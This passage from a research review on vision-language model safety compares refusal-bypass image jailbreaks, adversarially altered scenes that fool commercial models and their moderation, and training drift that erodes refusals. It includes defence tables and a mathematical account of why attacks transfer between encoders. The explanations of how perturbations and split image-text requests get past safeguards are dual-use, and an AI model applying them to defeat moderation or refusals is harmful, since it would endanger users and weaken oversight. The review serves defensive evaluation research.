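| Pixtral 12B | 61 | 63 | 2.1 | 35.5 | 9.0 | 53.4 |
| Pixtral Large | 50 | 60 | 0.8 | 44.3 | 11.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 47 | 31 | 31.1 | 30.2 | 7.8 | 30.9 |
| Qwen Omni | 35 | 33 | 40.0 | 26.1 | 7.0 | 26.9 |

The paper gives inconsistent success rates for GPT-4o. Its results section lists 0.067 for prompts with images and 0.043 for text, compared with 0.274 and 0.262 for GPT-5, which would mean that both rates rose by more than 20 percentage points. Yet the same section reports changes of +18% for images and −4% for text. These match the percentage-point differences between the GPT-5 rates and the appendix's rates for GPT-4o, which are 0.09 for images and 0.30 for text.

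The appendix is probably right. Of all GPT-4o's ratings, 19.25% were above 1, which is close to the average of the appendix's two rates, 0.09 and 0.30. The results section's rates, 0.067 and 0.043, average only 0.055. The results section also differs from the appendix on other first-generation models. For example, it gives Pixtral 12B a rate of 0.72 for images instead of 0.61.

The success rate matches the share of harm ratings above 1, so a response counts as a successful attack even if a rater considered its harm minor and negligible. By that standard, GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o overall (26.6% against 19.3%). It did better if only moderate harm or worse counts (12.7% against 15.2%), and also if only "very" or "extremely" harmful ratings count (5.5% against 9.4%). Claude's rates rose at all three thresholds, though from a low starting point.

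### What the ordinal model can and cannot separate

The five ratings have an order but no fixed distance between them, since the step from 1 to 2 may be smaller than the step from 4 to 5. Ford and colleagues therefore used an ordinal model, which estimates the odds that a rating exceeds each of the four boundaries. In simplified notation:

log odds(rating > k) = model and input type + prompt + rater − θₖ

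Here θₖ is the position of the boundary above rating k. The prompt and rater terms account for prompts that tend to draw worse responses and for people who rate more severely. For prompts with images, the estimate for GPT-5 is 1.43 higher than for GPT-4o, which multiplies the odds of a higher rating by about 4.2. For text prompts, the estimate for GPT-5 is 0.72 lower, which roughly halves the odds.

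The statistical model applies the same odds multiplier at every rating boundary, which fits the GPT ratings poorly. Across both kinds of prompt, GPT-5's odds of a rating above 1 were about 1.5 times GPT-4o's, but its odds of a rating above 3 were about 0.6 times GPT-4o's. The fitting procedure also didn't fully converge, so the exact estimates may be somewhat inaccurate.

Refusals are a more basic problem. A generic refusal and a useful, harmless answer both get a 1, so the harm scale can't distinguish a model that declines everything from one that handles difficult requests well. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the share of ratings at 1 fell only from 80.8% to 73.4%, even though refusals almost disappeared and harmless answers rose from 17.9% to 73.0%.

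The Claude models received low harm scores in Ford and colleagues' study, and most of their ratings were for harmless answers. Claude Sonnet 3.5 refused far less often than GPT-4o or either Qwen model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly refused at all. These counts don't support Ford and colleagues' explanation that the low scores came from high refusal rates.

The change of raters may account for some of the difference between generations. The first round had 17 raters and the second had 12. The analysis of refusals lists 29 people, so the two panels apparently had no members in common. Raters disagreed most often about whether a response deserved a 1 or a 2, the boundary that determines the success rate. If the second panel was slightly more inclined to choose "mildly harmful", newer models would look worse for that reason alone. The rater terms can't fully correct for this because each panel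 saw only one generation. Having the second panel rate a sample of the older responses would show how much this matters.

### A new product or a known training step

The changes between releases that Ford and colleagues call alignment drift may not be training drift. GPT-4o and GPT-5 may differ in their original training, safety training and external filters, and the study doesn't show that one started from the other's weights. Pixtral Large is also much larger than Pixtral 12B. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the differences to any particular cause because they accessed the models through the companies' services.

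Some of the change was probably intentional. OpenAI's reward for safe and helpful answers in GPT-5 should produce fewer refusals and more harmless answers. The increase in mild harm may be a side effect of the same method, but the study can't establish this.

Ghosal and colleagues compared R1-Onevision with its base model, which is much closer to a test of training drift because the training step between the two models is known. Comparing checkpoints from immediately before and after one stage, with the same prompts, judge and number of attempts, narrows down the cause further. The OLMo 3 results came from such comparisons.

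Even a thorough test applies only to the weights that were tested. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test of a model's responses before an update can guarantee its safety afterwards, even if the update uses harmless data. A developer who fine-tunes a model therefore has to test the updated version, whatever score the original received.

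## Which findings carry over from one class to another

A finding carries over if it also holds for another class. To assume that findings from thorough refusal bypass tests generally carry over to reasoning distortion and training drift, a developer would have to accept that attacks using images behave alike, that a defence against one class protects against the others, and that a model's score in one class predicts its score in another.

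Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. We can't infer anything about training drift from the claim about images, because drift can occur without an image.

### Jailbreak images that work on one model

If image attacks behave alike, they should transfer between models about equally well. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested this for refusal bypass on more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They optimised each image to make harmful, helpful answers more likely across many requests. Every image worked on the model it was made for in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not its language model had received safety training.

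The images had little or no effect on other models, even when the models shared a vision encoder or a language model. An image optimised against eight models at once worked on all eight but failed on every model outside the group.

Attack images transferred only between models that were near copies of each other. Four models started with the same encoder, language model and untrained projector, and differed only in how much extra data they were trained on. An image made for one of them raised the others' scores for answers that were both harmful and helpful from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the model it was made for. An image made to attack eight close relatives of a target model at once scored near the maximum on the target. But one related model, whose developers had trained its projector separately before training the rest, resisted even the attack made using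 eight relatives.

Schaeffer and colleagues were careful not to rule out transferable jailbreak images. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) later reported strong transfer with a method that varies and regularises the image during optimisation and aims for a target meaning instead of exact words. The failures to achieve transfer in 2024 therefore came at least partly from the methods available at the time.

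### Altered scenes that work on many models

Perturbations that make a model misidentify a scene transfer much more easily. Nie and colleagues created theirs using three public CLIP encoders and succeeded on an average of 77.1% of pictures across ten leading commercial models, and 81.7% across 14 others. Their altered pictures also reduced the average accuracy of six commercial models on questions about photographs from 60.7% to 16.1%.

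Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, reached success rates of up to 93% on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without querying those models beforehand, and up to 97% with a limited number of queries to the target. These figures are maximums, so they shouldn't be compared with Nie and colleagues' averages.

The contrast with jailbreak images is large, but the comparison isn't fair. A jailbreak image had to work for many different requests, while each altered scene only had to resemble one target. Attack methods had also improved. With the same three encoders, an older method succeeded on only 36.2% of pictures for the ten commercial models, less than half the newer method's rate. A fair test would change only the goal of the attack and keep the models, perturbation limit and optimisation method the same.

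Image attacks do not all behave alike, even within refusal bypass. Pictures of written requests, such as those by Gong and colleagues, worked on models from several developers without any optimisation. What an attack relies on seems to matter more than its class.

### What a rotation does to an attack

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation. They distinguish attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal representation, and show the difference with two simple networks that always give the same output. The first computes

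f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ(x) is the internal representation of input x, and w is the set of weights that turns it into an output. The second network stores the same information in different coordinates:

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw

The matrix Q cancels out, so w̃ · φ̃(x) = w · φ(x) for every input. An attack that changes x therefore has the same effect on both networks.

Now suppose an attacker adds a vector δ directly to the representation. In the first network, the output changes by w · δ. In the second, it changes by

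w̃ · δ = (Qᵀw) · δ = w · (Qδ)

The two effects are equal only if Q leaves the part of δ that affects the output unchanged. For example, let w and δ both be (1, 0), so the effect on the first network is 1. If Q rotates vectors by 60 degrees, the effect on the second network is 0.5. At 90 degrees it is zero, and at 120 degrees it is −0.5, so the attack pushes the output in the opposite direction.

Real representations have thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. If Q is a random rotation or reflection in H dimensions and δ is the best attack of its size on the first network, the transferred share R of the effect has an average size of

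E|R| ≈ √(2 / (πH))

With H = 4,096 this is √(2 / 12,868) ≈ 0.012, or an average of about 1.2% of the original effect, ignoring sign. Half of all such rotations reverse the effect, so the signed average is zero. Under the bound given by Gupta and colleagues, the chance of keeping at least a tenth of the effect, in either direction, is below three in a billion.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that independently trained networks differ by more than a random rotation, so the 1.2% figure illustrates the mechanism rather than predicting results for real models. Their experiments with language models still fit the pattern. They optimised soft prompts, which are vectors placed directly in a model's input sequence that don't correspond to any words. These prompts seldom worked on independently developed models, but they transferred well, often with no loss, between versions of one Llama model fine-tuned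 on different data. The activations of two such versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models.

### Do images count as inputs or representations?

The pixels of a jailbreak image are inputs, so by the formulas above, a change to them should transfer perfectly between models that compute the same function. Gupta and colleagues argue, however, that a vision-language model built from separate parts treats text as its real input, while an image acts more like a disturbance to its activations. The projector converts image vectors into a form that suits one particular language model, and they found that no two of the models they compared had similar image vectors at that point.

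Two experiments suggest that the encoder and projector tie a jailbreak image to one model. In the first, text attacks optimised on two vision-language models transferred to others, in some cases with 100% success, although the same text never worked on some models. In the second, optimising the image vectors at the projector's output, using only the language model, also produced attacks that transferred.

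The account doesn't directly explain why altered scenes transfer, since they pass through encoders and projectors too. But a small extension of the same mathematics suggests an answer. The attacker in this case doesn't try to add a particular vector to the target model. They move the altered picture x′ close to a target picture x* according to a public encoder E. Suppose the target model has a different encoder, Ẽ, whose vectors are a rotated version of E's. A rotation doesn't change distances, so

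|Ẽ(x′) − Ẽ(x*)| = |Q(E(x′) − E(x*))| = |E(x′) − E(x*)|

If two encoders differ only by a rotation, a picture that is close to the target for one is equally close for the other. The target model's projector was trained with its own encoder, so it passes on nearly the same output as it would for a real picture of the target scene. An attack that matches one picture to another therefore still works after the rotation, although an attack on the representation fails.

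On this reading, altered scenes carry over only between encoders that represent the same pictures as similar, but the encoders don't have to use the same coordinates. This fits the measurements of Nie and colleagues, who compared encoders with centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA measures how similarly two models arrange the same set of pictures, and rotating the vectors doesn't change the score. The team found considerable similarity between CLIP and the encoders of two open target models, LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL3.5. Some of the highest values were outside the final layer, so their attack uses several late layers.

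CKA would be a poor guide to whether attacks that add a vector transfer between models. If Q is a rotation, Gupta and colleagues' two networks get a perfect CKA score, even though the attack loses nearly all its effect. Some of their independent language models had CKA scores as high as 0.99 but cosine similarity below 0.05.

The explanation remains a hypothesis for the strongest models, because outsiders can't measure the encoders of GPT-5 or Claude. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also show that ten vision encoders focus on quite different parts of the same photograph. Their attack uses a separate model's answers to find which regions matter, and optimises against several types of encoder at once.

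One easily tested prediction is that jailbreak images made by matching a harmful picture, as Shayegani and colleagues did, will transfer between encoders better than images optimised through a language model. Their experiments don't settle this because they used models built on the encoder they attacked.

### Defences that stop one attack and miss another

A defence is unlikely to protect against several classes if it doesn't work reliably within one. In *OmniSafeBench-MM*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) compared 15 defences against image jailbreaks. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer was harmful, addressed the request and contained a reasonable amount of detail. The table shows attack success rates in percent for some of these defences on GPT-4o. HIMRD, the only new attack here, splits a harmful request between the image and the text.

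| Defence | What it does | CSDJ | FigStep | MML | HIMRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.0 | 9.7 | 56.6 | 12.9 |
| AdaShield-S | Adds a protective instruction | 9.1 | 1.3 | 37.9 | 1.4 |
| JailGuard | Looks for inconsistent answers to altered copies of the input | 3.1 | 9.1 | 56.1 | 10.1 |
| QGuard | Screens the request | 18.7 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| MLLM-Protector | Checks the answer and rewrites it if harmful | 14.9 | 4.6 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
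| Llama Guard 3 | Checks the answer | 18.4 | 8.5 | 19.9 | 7.6 |

JailGuard was the best defence against CSDJ but did almost nothing against MML. QGuard stopped nearly all MML attacks but few CSDJ attacks. A developer who tested defences against only one of these attacks would have chosen one that barely worked against the other. The table also doesn't report how many harmless requests each defence blocked, so a filter that rejected anything resembling a puzzle could score very well against MML.

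Refusal training has similar gaps. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on safety examples with images, which cut the success rate of the HIMRD attack from 20.2% to 1.2% and of the FigStep attack from 15.5% to zero. The success rate of MML rose from 0.7% to 1.1% according to their table, or from 0.9% to 1.7% according to their text. Either way, MML rarely worked on this model, and the increase is too small to support their suggestion that the training created a new weakness.

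Refusal training does little to help when a model mistakes an acne medicine for a prenatal supplement, because little in the misread input would trigger a refusal. Training drift can also remove refusals that the model has already learned.

Filters that check the answer have an advantage against jailbreaks, because a harmful answer is in plain language even when the request is disguised. Azulay and colleagues found that a small 0.6-billion-parameter filter flagged most answers that complied with requests written in their visual cipher, and rarely flagged refusals. The filter also has its own weights, so fine-tuning the main model doesn't weaken it. It could also catch harmful answers caused by training drift, although none of these studies measured that.

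The same filter would probably miss the false answer about the acne medicine. "Yes, this product is safe during pregnancy" is a harmless sentence about a supplement, and only the picture makes it dangerous. Giving the filter the picture too might not help if the perturbation also affects the filter. When Nie and colleagues asked commercial models to moderate altered pictures, the models described violent scenes as people walking near a wall or as a decorated kitchen.

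### Robust encoders against dictated answers

Encoders trained on perturbed images defend against reasoning distortion, though not completely. They might also help against optimised jailbreak images, which depend on small pixel changes.

*Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing this. A picture of baseball players contained text meant to take over the model's answer, and an optimiser altered the pixels to make that text more effective. The researchers then told the model to ignore any writing in the picture. They measured the attacker's remaining penalty after 300 steps, so a higher penalty means a more resistant model.

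With ordinary LLaVA-1.5, the penalty was 2.0 without the safety instruction, and the attack succeeded outright with it. With FARE's encoder, the penalty was 7.0 without the instruction and 7.2 with it. With Delta2, a version of LLaVA trained much more heavily on perturbed pictures, the instruction raised the penalty from 12.4 to 21.1. Robust training therefore made it harder to force a chosen answer by altering the picture, and in the most robust model it also made the safety instruction more effective.

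The result only partly carries over to refusal bypass. The dictated answer was an insult followed by a refusal to continue, not help with a forbidden request. McDonald and colleagues had also written the start of a correct answer for the model, and without it the instruction made little difference. There is also no obvious reason why a robust encoder would stop attacks like FigStep, which rely on readable text.

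### Longer reasoning at run time

Giving a model more time to reason looks like a more general defence, because it isn't designed for any particular attack. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) tested it on OpenAI's o1 models. On tasks with clear rules, such as solving an arithmetic problem while ignoring a planted message, the attack success rate often fell towards zero as the models reasoned longer.

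The results for jailbreaks were mixed. Forty human testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to get a forbidden answer from o1-preview at the lowest reasoning setting and 22.6 at the highest, but the three settings in between all averaged about 16. An automated attacker that kept rewording its requests succeeded within a few attempts at every setting. Zaremba and colleagues attributed the attacker's success to the test, because many of the reworded requests no longer broke OpenAI's policy.

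Zaremba and colleagues also tested a version of o1 with vision on Attack-Bard, a set of 200 altered photographs that other researchers had made to fool Google's Bard. More reasoning consistently improved accuracy, and they concluded that the benefit extends to images. McDonald and colleagues read the same results less favourably. The attack success rate fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown, and more reasoning also improved accuracy on the unaltered photographs. Some of the gain may therefore have come from better image classification in general.

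McDonald and colleagues propose that reasoning helps only if the model can still represent the altered picture reasonably well. They asked several models to classify the Attack-Bard photographs with and without a chain of thought. The table shows accuracy in percent. The first three models chose from 30 labels and the last two from 1,000.

| Model | Original, no reasoning | Original, reasoning | Altered, no reasoning | Altered, reasoning |
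|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 38.0 | 44.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with FARE | 61.5 | 71.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 |
| Delta2 | 62.0 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.0 | 67.5 | 13.0 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 63.5 | 68.5 | 27.0 | 27.5 |

They conclude that only the robust models, FARE and Delta2, gained significantly on altered pictures. This depends on their strict threshold of p < 0.01, since LLaVA's gain (p = 0.042) and Qwen's (p = 0.013) would both pass the more common threshold of 0.05. LLaVA gained 13 pictures out of 200 and FARE gained 19, a small difference. The more convincing pattern is that reasoning helped the ordinary models at most about half as much on altered pictures as on the originals, while the robust models gained as much on both.

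A test on a single model gives stronger evidence. Thousands of extra reasoning tokens did little to improve the results of InternVL3.5, an open model trained to reason, on altered pictures. After McDonald and colleagues made the model's encoder more robust, the same extra reasoning improved its results significantly. One picture showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The robust version's reasoning mentioned the snout 28 times, and its answer was right. The original version's reasoning mentioned the snout four times and described it as absent, and its answer was wrong.

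In another experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified the photographs using only descriptions written by other models. LLaVA described an altered photograph of an American coot, a water bird, as a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" at both low and high reasoning effort. With Delta2's description of a black bird, Claude answered "redshank" at low effort and "American coot" at high effort. Across the whole set, extra reasoning didn't improve Claude's results when the descriptions came from LLaVA.

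This shows that reasoning can't recover information that a description has lost. The finding may not apply to a model that processes the image directly, because the image vectors may contain more information than a short description does. The small gains by o1 and LLaVA suggest that some useful information remains.

In Zaremba and colleagues' experiments, extra reasoning usually helped against soft tokens, which work like soft prompts, even though the attacker was changing the model's internal input directly. But the arithmetic problem in those tasks was still intact elsewhere in the prompt, so the model only had to disregard the planted part. When an attacker alters the only picture of a medicine, the model has no intact copy to reason from. More reasoning did nothing to protect GPT-5.5 from Nie and colleagues' altered scenes, for instance.

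Training drift limits this defence in a different way. Ghosal and colleagues tested five multimodal reasoning models with and without a chain of thought, and found that the written reasoning made attacks more likely to work. The benefit for o1 therefore can't be assumed for every reasoning model. Early safety reminders helped such models much more, which suggests that the content of the reasoning matters more than its length.

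### Do scores in one class predict scores in another?

A direct test would measure many models on all three classes with fixed methods and check whether the rankings agree. None of the studies discussed so far did this, but two of them tested both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Gallivanone and colleagues' image jailbreaks succeeded less often on Claude than on GPT-5.5, but Claude detected fewer of the unsafe pictures that Nie and colleagues had altered to get past moderation than GPT-5.5 did.

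A developer choosing between these two models on jailbreak scores alone would have chosen the one that missed more of the altered pictures. However, one pair of models is weak evidence about the general relationship, and content filters may explain part of the difference in jailbreak scores.

With ten models, the correlation between the two rankings would need to be at least about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Researchers would also have to control for general ability before concluding that safety in one class predicts safety in another, because a model's skill at reading images affects both scores.

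A good score on a jailbreak test doesn't rule out training drift. Emergent misalignment can leave that score almost unchanged, and text-only tests can miss drift that appears only with images.

### When one failure makes another easier

Carry-over is easy to confuse with interaction, where one failure changes how likely or severe another is. For example, reasoning training made image jailbreaks easier on R1-Onevision, but this doesn't mean findings about drift also hold for jailbreaks. Two failures can interact strongly even if they have different mechanisms and need different defences.

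Measuring an interaction takes four results: with neither failure, with each one alone and with both. If S is the average harm score, then

I = (S_both − S_drift) − (S_attack − S_neither)

The first bracket is the harm that an attack adds after the model has drifted, and the second is the harm it adds before. Fang and colleagues published all four results for several models, on a scale from 0 to 5. For Qwen2.5-VL and R1-Onevision,

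I = (4.2 − 3.6) − (3.6 − 1.5) = 0.6 − 2.1 = −1.5

The attack added less harm after reasoning training than before, even though the total was higher. For Llama 3.2 Vision and Mulberry-Llama, the result is

I = (3.4 − 2.0) − (2.5 − 2.3) = 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2

In the second case, the attack added more harm after training than before. Total harm under attack rose in both cases, but only the second shows that drift made the attack itself more effective.

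Later training can also weaken an attack. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised an image against a model after one pass through its training data, then tried the image on later versions of the same model. The score for harmful, helpful answers fell from 87.5% after one pass to about 40% after three, close to the 30% the model scored with no attack. The image had depended on details of the weights that further training changed.

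Fine-tuning a model offers little lasting protection against adversarial images, because an attacker who has the new weights can make a new image. Light fine-tuning may not even disable the old attack. Gupta and colleagues' soft prompts still worked after up to 800 steps of fine-tuning, so a slightly adapted open model may remain vulnerable to attacks built for the original.

### Findings across the three classes

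The table covers carry-over only and leaves interactions out. "Untested" means that none of the studies discussed so far made the comparison.

| Finding | From | To | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised images seldom transfer between models | Refusal bypass | Reasoning distortion | Contradicted | Nie and colleagues' altered scenes worked on ten commercial models |
| Transfer requires models to use aligned internal coordinates | Refusal bypass | Reasoning distortion | Untested | The mathematics suggests that matching attacks don't need it |
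| Refusal training protects the model | Refusal bypass | Reasoning distortion | Contradicted | A model that sees a harmless scene has nothing to refuse |
| Refusal training protects the model | Refusal bypass | Training drift | Contradicted | Later training can weaken refusals |
| Robust encoders resist optimised pixels | Reasoning distortion | Refusal bypass | Supported, indirectly | McDonald and colleagues made it harder to dictate an answer |
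| Robust encoders resist readable pictures | Reasoning distortion | Refusal bypass | Untested | Clear text should remain legible |
| Output filters catch harmful answers | Refusal bypass | Reasoning distortion | Untested | A false answer can look harmless without the picture |
| Output filters catch harmful answers | Refusal bypass | Training drift | Untested | The filter's weights don't change with the model's |
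| Longer reasoning reduces attack success | Refusal bypass | Reasoning distortion | Contradicted for most ordinary encoders | Gains were small or absent unless the encoder was robust |
| Longer reasoning reduces attack success | Refusal bypass | Training drift | Contradicted for five models | Skipping the chain of thought lowered attack success |
| A better score means a safer model | Refusal bypass | Reasoning distortion | Contradicted for one pair of models | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 changed places |
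| A better score means a safer model | Refusal bypass | Training drift | Contradicted | A jailbreak benchmark largely missed emergent misalignment |
| A better score means a safer model | Reasoning distortion | Training drift | Untested | No study measured both on the same models |
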